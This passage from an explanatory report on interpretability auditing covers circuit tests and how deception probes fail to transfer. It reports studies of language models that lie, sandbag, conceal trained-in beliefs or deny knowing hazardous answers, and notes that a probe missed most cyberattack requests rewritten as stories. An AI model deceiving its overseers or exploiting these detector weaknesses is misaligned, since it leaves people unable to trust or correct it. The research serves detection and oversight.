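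In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on another sentence, such as "Tom and Anna found a coin. Tom gave it to", and copies the activations that supposedly represent "the giver was named first" into the run on the original sentence. If the algorithm is right, the model should now answer "Kristi", the person named second, even though "Kristi gave it to Kristi" makes no sense. We would not expect this answer from a model that tracks the giver's name rather than its position. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Replacing the Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was the same type of test.

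*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that shouldn't affect the model's performance if the hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is that a component represents only the giver's position, the researcher can replace its activation with one from any other sentence in which the giver has the same position. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive activations from random sentences. The researcher makes all these replacements at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A large drop means that the hypothesis left out something the model uses.

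Causal scrubbing is less likely to reject a vague hypothesis than a specific one. For example, the hypothesis that every component uses every detail of its input allows no replacements, so it passes automatically. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements, so researchers need to report both the score and how many replacements it allowed.

### Five formal tests of a circuit

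Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from small networks compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The *induction* circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the *docstring* circuit predicts variable names in code documentation. Both are in very small models. The other two are in GPT-2 small and handle the tasks already described, choosing who receives an object and naming a later year.

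| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Number of prompts on which it does | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | A general measure of dependence, compared with shuffled data | Both compiled circuits, induction |
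| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one over 90% of the time | Share of irrelevant connections that matter less | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of 100 random circuits it beats | All four discovered circuits, for random circuits up to a certain size |
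| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of 100 random circuits that do less harm | All four against connections outside the circuit; all but docstring against connections from the whole model |

Nobody knows in advance which connections are irrelevant, so to test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the path's connections. They apply a Bonferroni correction because they test many connections in each circuit.

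The two circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three strict tests, yet they were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's connections. Both results can be true because a circuit can be far better than a random part of the network and still leave out some of what the model does. The circuits also included unnecessary connections, since removing about half the connections from the circuit for years, or a fifth from the one for recipients, barely changed how well they matched the model.

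In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the researcher finds evidence against it. With too little data, almost any circuit passes. For example, a circuit that does worse than the full model on three quarters of all prompts would still pass the equivalence test about 77% of the time if it were tested on only 20 prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss bad circuits. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests work in the more usual way, in which a small sample makes it harder to pass.

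The necessity results also depend on how the researcher removes a circuit. Replacing either GPT-2 circuit's activations with ones from altered prompts did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations this way. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

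Even if a circuit beats every random circuit it is compared with, some other circuit might do equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. If a researcher sets either component to zero, the other alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because the two are the same size and play identical roles.

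Interventions can show which explanation is correct. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. This refutes the claim that only B matters, because if that were true, the output would be 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only A matters, which leaves the correct explanation, that the network uses both. A necessity test would also have cast doubt on the claim that only A matters, because removing A alone doesn't change the output.

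Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a slightly larger network. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of its possible circuits, 85 reproduced this behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron in a way that fits its activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network where each could be running, and found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

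Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity.

These counts somewhat overstate the practical problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and an auditor may not care about that difference. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly in the same network, so even a perfect result can't, in principle, establish which algorithm the network uses.

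### When the researcher's map does the work

A researcher who proposes an algorithm usually doesn't know where the network stores the algorithm's variables. The standard solution is to train a map that transforms the activations so that each variable occupies a few coordinates, and then to swap those coordinates between inputs. Restricting the map to rotations amounts to assuming that each variable lies along certain directions, but the definition of an interchange intervention also allows more complex maps.

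Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activation and produce a new activation that makes the rest of the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

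This also happened in practice with a flexible map, where the algorithm for choosing the recipient matched Pythia models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models can't do the task at all. With rotations, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Simple maps can also mislead, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

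In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy was low, which suggests the map had memorized facts about particular names. Tests on new names and on random networks can both catch this problem and take little work.

In such a study, the researcher may have a specific hypothesis about the algorithm but has none about its location in the network. Training the map is a search over possible locations, and allowing more kinds of map makes the search larger. As with the choice of a layer, the researcher has to finish this search before looking at the test data.

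### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues (2026) also measured how much circuits change from one search to the next in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, and about 0.8 when they used paraphrased prompts or new data from the same generator.

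Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The faster approximations that make circuit searches practical raised this variation above the average effect. Because a search keeps or discards each connection based on its estimated effect, a small change in that estimate can determine whether the connection appears in the circuit.

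Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On the task of naming a later year, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts. On the task of choosing the recipient, the overlap could be as low as 0.07, but this is weaker evidence because none of those circuits explained much. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

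Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the circuits found on different draws of prompts have an average overlap above 0.8. They add that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, since some of it may be noise that better methods could remove.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits that share few connections may still be parts of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, which the model should continue with D. They built the sequences from words ranging from rare to very common and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

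The searches found different circuits for copying rare and common words, with larger circuits for rarer words. Much of this apparent specialization came from the search, since repeated searches at the same frequency also returned different circuits. Connections found for only one frequency helped with the others too, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the copying.

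A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and answering from memory when given another. They first confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. Their method then detected the difference in both the circuits and what the circuits did. For the copying task, it could still have missed effects of roughly one to three percentage points, or differences in features within a component.

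Given this result, variation between circuits is less worrying than it seems from the overlap figures. The result also means that a single extracted circuit probably captures only part of the mechanism, as A alone did in the two-component network. Repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs is a practical way to find the stable part.

### What a confirmed mechanism has survived

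A positive result can raise the odds of a hypothesis by a factor of 16 only when the rival is pure chance. If the rival is another circuit that passes the test equally often, the factor is 1, and the result gives no reason to prefer either. More data of the same kind won't help. In the two-component network, a million ordinary inputs would leave A and B tied, whereas two well-chosen interventions settle the question. The number of observations a targeted test needs therefore depends on the rival it has to rule out.

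A test confirms a mechanism only relative to the alternatives it was compared with, such as a random network, a hundred random circuits or another named algorithm. Researchers can easily overlook an alternative that matters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both looked credible, and only a third study showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made them hard to compare.

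How much this matters depends on the auditor's goal. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it. A and B predict behaviour on ordinary inputs equally well. But an auditor who wants to disable a harmful behaviour could confirm that A is sufficient, remove it, and find that the model behaves exactly as before because B is still there.

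## When the expected signature is wrong

Preregistration, fresh data and good null models protect an auditor against false findings, but they don't help an auditor who has guessed the wrong signal. A model's activations can separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly along one direction while the auditor tests another. The further apart the two directions are, the more data the auditor needs.

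### The price of a wrong template

Suppose the true signal is $s$ and the auditor expects the template $u$. Rescaling the activations to make the noise white turns these into $\tilde s = \Sigma^{-1/2}s$ and $\tilde u = \Sigma^{-1/2}u$. The length of $\tilde s$ is the matched filter's signal-to-noise ratio, $\Delta$. The auditor projects each rescaled activation onto $\tilde u$, so the signal shifts the average score by $\tilde u^\top\tilde s$, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of $\lVert\tilde u\rVert$. The auditor therefore achieves a ratio of

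$$\frac{\tilde u^\top\tilde s}{\lVert\tilde u\rVert} = r\,\Delta, \qquad r = \frac{\tilde u^\top\tilde s}{\lVert\tilde u\rVert\,\lVert\tilde s\rVert},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the template and the true signal after whitening. The matched filter's requirement of $N\Delta^2 \approx 6.2$ therefore becomes $N r^2\Delta^2 \approx 6.2$, and the number of observations grows by $1/r^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Observations relative to the right template | Power without the extra observations |
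|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 0.45 | 4.9 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 18% |
| 0.16 | 39 | 11% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 5% |

If $r$ is negative, more data makes a one-sided test worse, because deception lowers the score that the auditor expects it to raise.

A corrected search over 32,768 candidates needs 4.9 times as much data as a single test with the right direction. It therefore beats a single template once $1/r^2$ exceeds 4.9, which happens when $r$ falls below about 0.45. The omnibus test in 4,096 dimensions needs 37 times as much data, so its break-even point is about 0.16. (A direction drawn at random has a typical $r$ of only 1/64.)

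These break-even points are for Gaussian noise with a known covariance that is the same with and without the signal, and for a list of candidates that contains the true direction. If the closest candidate has a correlation of only 0.7 with the true direction, the search needs about 10 times as much data as the ideal test, and the break-even point drops to about 0.32. The omnibus test's break-even point rises to about 0.25 with 723 dimensions instead of 4,096.

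An auditor who has to judge a single transcript can't make up for a bad template by averaging over more transcripts. With $\Delta = 3$, for example, a template that has a correlation of 0.3 with the true signature lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.74.

The auditor usually doesn't know $r$, since calculating it requires the true direction. Estimating that direction takes labelled examples of the real failure, which are very hard to get for deception.

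### Why good labels for deception are missing

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

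Some apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, and Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. To distinguish a reflex from planned deception, researchers can change what the other party seems to believe and check whether the behaviour changes too.

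Role-play creates another ambiguity. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the lie as a scene that described its rigid posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK counts the lie as dishonest, although a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't trying to deceive the reader.

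A prompt can also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen, and it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the instructions changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its false statement wasn't a lie.

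Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

- Researchers could try to detect any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs.
- They could take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works when the model spells out its intent, but a detector tested only on such cases may miss deception that the model doesn't put into words.
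- They could fine-tune a model to hold a belief and lie about it. The training may produce a reflex instead, and checking that the belief took hold is as hard as checking any other belief.
- They could study models that act in realistic settings, where actions may reveal beliefs. Realistic cases also have more competing explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple deception generalize. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can test it without the missing examples.

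Researchers can still measure how well a probe carries over from one imperfect stand-in to another.

### A powerful test of something else

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training texts, which may not be the property it is named after. The probe can then have high statistical power, but for a hypothesis the auditor never meant to test.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* checks for this with answers where truth and obedience conflict. The model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the researchers compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception was a probe whose scale was reversed on several other tests. In the usual training data, honest models are also obedient,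 so the probes had apparently learned a good deal about obedience.

The researchers then trained a probe on additional examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer predicts truth. They tested it on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, with true and false answers placed after the same character prompt. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.33 to 0.90 for the earlier probes. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all the checks for obedience and similar confounders but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the character test.

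*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. A standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also built directions from the activations of models playing deceptive and honest characters. Adding characters who deny what they know improved the ranking, but the direction built from them did so by flagging nearly every "I do not know", whether it was true or false.

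In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without any access to the activations. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials, all of them exactly the same sentence. In that comparison, the character-based directions at Llama's middle layer did no better than random ones.

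They then wrote a template for the hypothesis they actually cared about, which was that the model knows the answer it denies knowing. They took questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, added the same scripted denial to each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

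### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one kind of deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three others. The training scenarios were short role-plays that gave the model a chance to lie. Another language model labelled the answers, and removing the ambiguous ones left 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers.

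In two of the test sets, the model plays a stock trader. In one, it decides whether to disclose that it used insider information. In the other, it has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. The third set covers sandbagging, in which the model follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks.

The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.874 for the confirmations, 0.706 for the reports and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from each test set reached at least 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction to read it.

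If the scores are Gaussian, these figures give a rough estimate of $r$. For sandbagging, the role-play probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.38 and the probe trained on sandbagging has one of 1.59, so $r$ is about 0.24 and the role-play probe needs about 17 times as much data. For the reports $r$ is about a third, and for the confirmations it is about 0.7. Two of the three values are below 0.45. In those two cases, a corrected search would have needed less data if its list of 32,768 candidates had contained a direction as good as the better probe. All three values are above 0.16, so even these poor templates would need less data than an omnibus test in 4,096 dimensions.

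To explain the losses, Yoo and Skapars split the training activations into 100 principal components and looked for small subsets that transfer. For the reports and for sandbagging, a probe trained on role-play using about 15 components performed nearly as well as one trained on the test set, but choosing those components required labelled test examples. The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer well. Many seemed to represent surface features of the role-play answers, such as an explicit "No".

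The study's remedy uses no test data. A language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap to the components chosen with labels. On sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap. The study covers one small model and one training set, so it is weak evidence about how often this remedy would work.

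### How far other probes carry over

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer between kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on true and false statements about any one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four, and on some benchmarks of deception. But the probes were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of around 0.55, on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the instructions ask for dishonest statements, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

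But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so a general direction did exist, even though training on a single kind had not found it.

The researchers also measured how similar the probes were. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they calculated

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. If both probes are matched filters, with weights of the form $\Sigma^{-1}s$, this equals the correlation $r$ between their templates. (The match is approximate here, because the covariance of the test data includes the signal as well as the noise.) The measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Template mismatch therefore accounts for nearly all of the failures in this study. Unfortunately, calculating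 $r$ requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so an auditor can't use it to predict transfer to a failure that nobody has examples of.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports some of the strongest positive results. A probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. A probe trained on English lies did the same in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the topic test used only 12 facts per subject, and all its lies followed the same "fiction game" prompt, while the honest answers followed plain questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt.

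Nyoma also transferred probes between model families, using a representation that doesn't depend on any one model's coordinates. The average AUROC was 0.933, and it fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The drop suggests that sharing a prompt raised the score, but a shared prompt can't explain the 0.821.

A generic probe can also do very well on one dataset and fail on another. Across the ten deception datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used, their generic probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. Probes trained on the datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Their oracle, which picks the best probe for each dataset afterwards, raised the average to 0.797.

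A fairer test used artificial datasets, each built around one of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe for the matching kind beat the generic probe on 12 datasets, but it was among the three best probes on only 8. Naming the kind of deception in advance seems to help, but human categories such as "bluff" and "concealment" don't correspond neatly to separate directions in the model.

More access to the model may not solve the problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of four language models and varied how many layers the auditor could see. For kinds of lies absent from the training data, seeing more layers did not always improve detection, but a larger probe kept helping.

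### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Most of these tests use models that lie because a prompt tells them to or puts them under pressure. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared such lies with lies that a model had learned in training. They tested prompted lies in 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using 64 prompts that gave different reasons to lie. Two kinds of activation probe, trained on simpler lies, detected the prompted lies better in more capable models.

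For the second kind, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models' chains of thought show that they hold the beliefs they deny. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Chance is 0.5. The median for a standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained liars. For a probe that reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

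Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The standard probe was near chance on these models too, so it apparently fails on this type of lie. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted models, which suggests that training had weakened or altered the signal it detects. A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had selected those models for chains of thought that reveal the lie.

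*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how an average can hide such a difference. Its detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It almost perfectly separated lies told on instruction from truthful answers, but flagged only 9% and 2% of the lies the models told without instruction. The researchers note that these lies are subtle and don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

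A model under pressure to hide a signature may also change it, which could make a probe that works today fail later.

### The right direction in a much longer text

A template also includes an assumption about how the signal is spread over a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts, with its scores averaged over all tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the attack, averaging shrinks their contribution by a factor of 9,000.

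The researchers then designed a nonlinear probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest average. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training data still contained no long prompts. Knowing that an attack may occupy a small part of a prompt was enough to correct this part of the template. But the new probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The work informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

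### Rare deception and false alarms

Even a probe that transfers well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that deception occurs in 1 of 10,000 transcripts, and that the probe detects 90% of it with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, the probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 90, but this only raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

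Current probes often do worse than this example assumes. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the rate was 73.2% after they corrected it. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught even half of the lies on any model.

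The AUROC doesn't show the problem because it compares pairs of scores without accounting for how rare deception is. If scores are Gaussian, the probe in the example has an AUROC of 0.995. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9998. The two AUROCs are almost identical, but the first detector produces about 110 false alarms for every real one, while the second produces one.

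In a new setting, the scores of honest and deceptive answers may also shift together, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts every answer on the same side of the old threshold. At Llama's middle layer, a standard probe ranked the denials of knowledge well, but it flagged none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. On Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52.

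An auditor can raise the threshold. In the Gaussian example, raising it until the false-positive rate falls to 0.009% reduces detection to about 45%, and about a third of the alarms are then real. Setting such a threshold takes many honest transcripts, because even 100,000 would produce only about nine false alarms.

Independent evidence helps more. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both detectors flag 81 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and about 100 honest ones, so 45% of the joint alarms are real. If a third such detector must also agree, almost 99% of the joint alarms are real, but 27% of the deceptive transcripts are missed. If the second detector instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 1.6% of the two detectors' joint alarms are real. Probes on neighbouring layers, or probes trained on the same data, are likely to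 share many mistakes, while a language model that reads the text may make different ones.

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with such a reader, a language model that received the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because real attacks are rare. The combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although these estimates were very uncertain.

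Running the same probe again on the same transcript gives no new evidence. An auditor can instead vary the situation that caused an alarm and see whether the alarm recurs, but this gives new evidence only if the variations remove whatever might have caused a false alarm, such as the topic. The auditor can also collect more ordinary transcripts, but this is slow. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is deceptive, the overall alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.0089%, and detecting that increase with 80% power would take nearly 8 million transcripts, even if the auditor knew the exact alarm rate on honest transcripts.

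## Experiments that compare named and unnamed targets

An ideal experiment on the value of a hypothesis would give two groups of auditors the same model and budget, and tell only one group which behaviour to look for. The studies from 2025 and 2026 don't meet this standard, but several of them test the same tools with and without a named target, or measure how well an auditor does in one of those conditions.

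The most direct comparisons involve SAEs. A researcher with a concept in mind can look for it among an SAE's features, or collect labelled examples and train an ordinary probe.

### When the concept has a name

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The ordinary probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone.

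The researchers expected SAEs to help most when good labels are scarce. If single features already correspond to concepts, an SAE probe has far fewer weights to learn than an ordinary probe, so it should fit less noise. They therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made the classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested the probes on texts unlike those used in training.

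To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods using validation data and only then looks at the test score. They then added SAE probes to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data or imbalanced classes. With wrong labels or unfamiliar texts, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

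One task was to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. An auditor who had read only a description like "mentions of living rooms" would not have expected this.

An earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as the earlier study had done. But the ordinary probes were still using only one token. When those probes could use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

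Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts that they had sampled from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts that did or did not express each concept. The researchers used 144 examples per concept for training and about 72 for testing, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. These are the average AUROCs across two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

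| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| A language model that reads the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

If the scores were Gaussian, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 2.2 for the difference of means, 2.0 for the feature chosen with labels and 0.7 for the feature chosen by its description. The feature chosen with labels would then need about 1.3 times as much data as the difference of means, and the feature chosen by its description about 9.5 times as much. These figures are rough, because SAE features are zero on many texts and the AUROCs are averages over 500 concepts, but they suggest that the SAEs usually contained a suitable feature and that the descriptions led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame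 the descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. An auditor who names a concept in advance and then picks a feature by its description may therefore be running a targeted test with the wrong template.

The word counts, which require no access to the model, did nearly as well as the best SAE features. Many of these concepts were evidently easy to recognize from vocabulary alone, which is unlikely to be true of deception.

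In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported a similar result for a safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on jailbreaks, which disguise such requests and did not appear in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and a combination of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the jailbreaks. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the jailbreaks, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

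SAEs also did poorly at interventions in Wu and colleagues' tests. The researchers added a concept's direction to the activations to make the model write about the concept, and a language model rated the result from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, the difference of means 0.239, and SAE features 0.165. Using labels to choose the SAE feature didn't help this time. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the finding that SAEs steer poorly. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and described features with their own pipeline, SAEs scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. But the pipeline is supervised, so this result also depends on having labels for a named concept.

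### When nobody has named the concept

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs are often a poor choice for acting on known concepts. They argue that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong task, and that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to name.

Their best evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that several of them helped develop. The researcher trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picks the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe each one. The researcher then tests these descriptions as hypotheses on held-out texts. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as methods that ask a language model to propose hypotheses from the texts.

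This search is sound because the held-out texts protect against flukes, as do corrections for multiple comparisons and the knockoffs described earlier. But the researcher needs to know the outcome for every text, such as the clicks each headline received. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no outcome to predict.

Kantamneni and colleagues also made two small discoveries using SAE features. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Most of the mismatched sentences did look ungrammatical. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a feature distinguished human writing from AI writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation. The AI texts were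 more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style.

The researchers treat these cases as further evidence against SAEs, because an ordinary probe could have led to the same conclusions. In the punctuation case, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it scored highest on punctuation marks. But they had already found the problem with the SAE, so this tests whether a probe can confirm the discovery more than whether a probe would have led them to it. They acknowledge that SAEs have a practical advantage here because published descriptions of the features already exist, and that an SAE can separate several influences that a single probe would combine.

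Peng and colleagues can therefore answer the critics' interpretation of the negative results, because a method can be bad at detecting known concepts and still suggest useful new ones. But their distinction doesn't establish that SAEs help auditors find hidden behaviours, and testing that requires experiments in which an auditor has to find one.

### Three auditing agents

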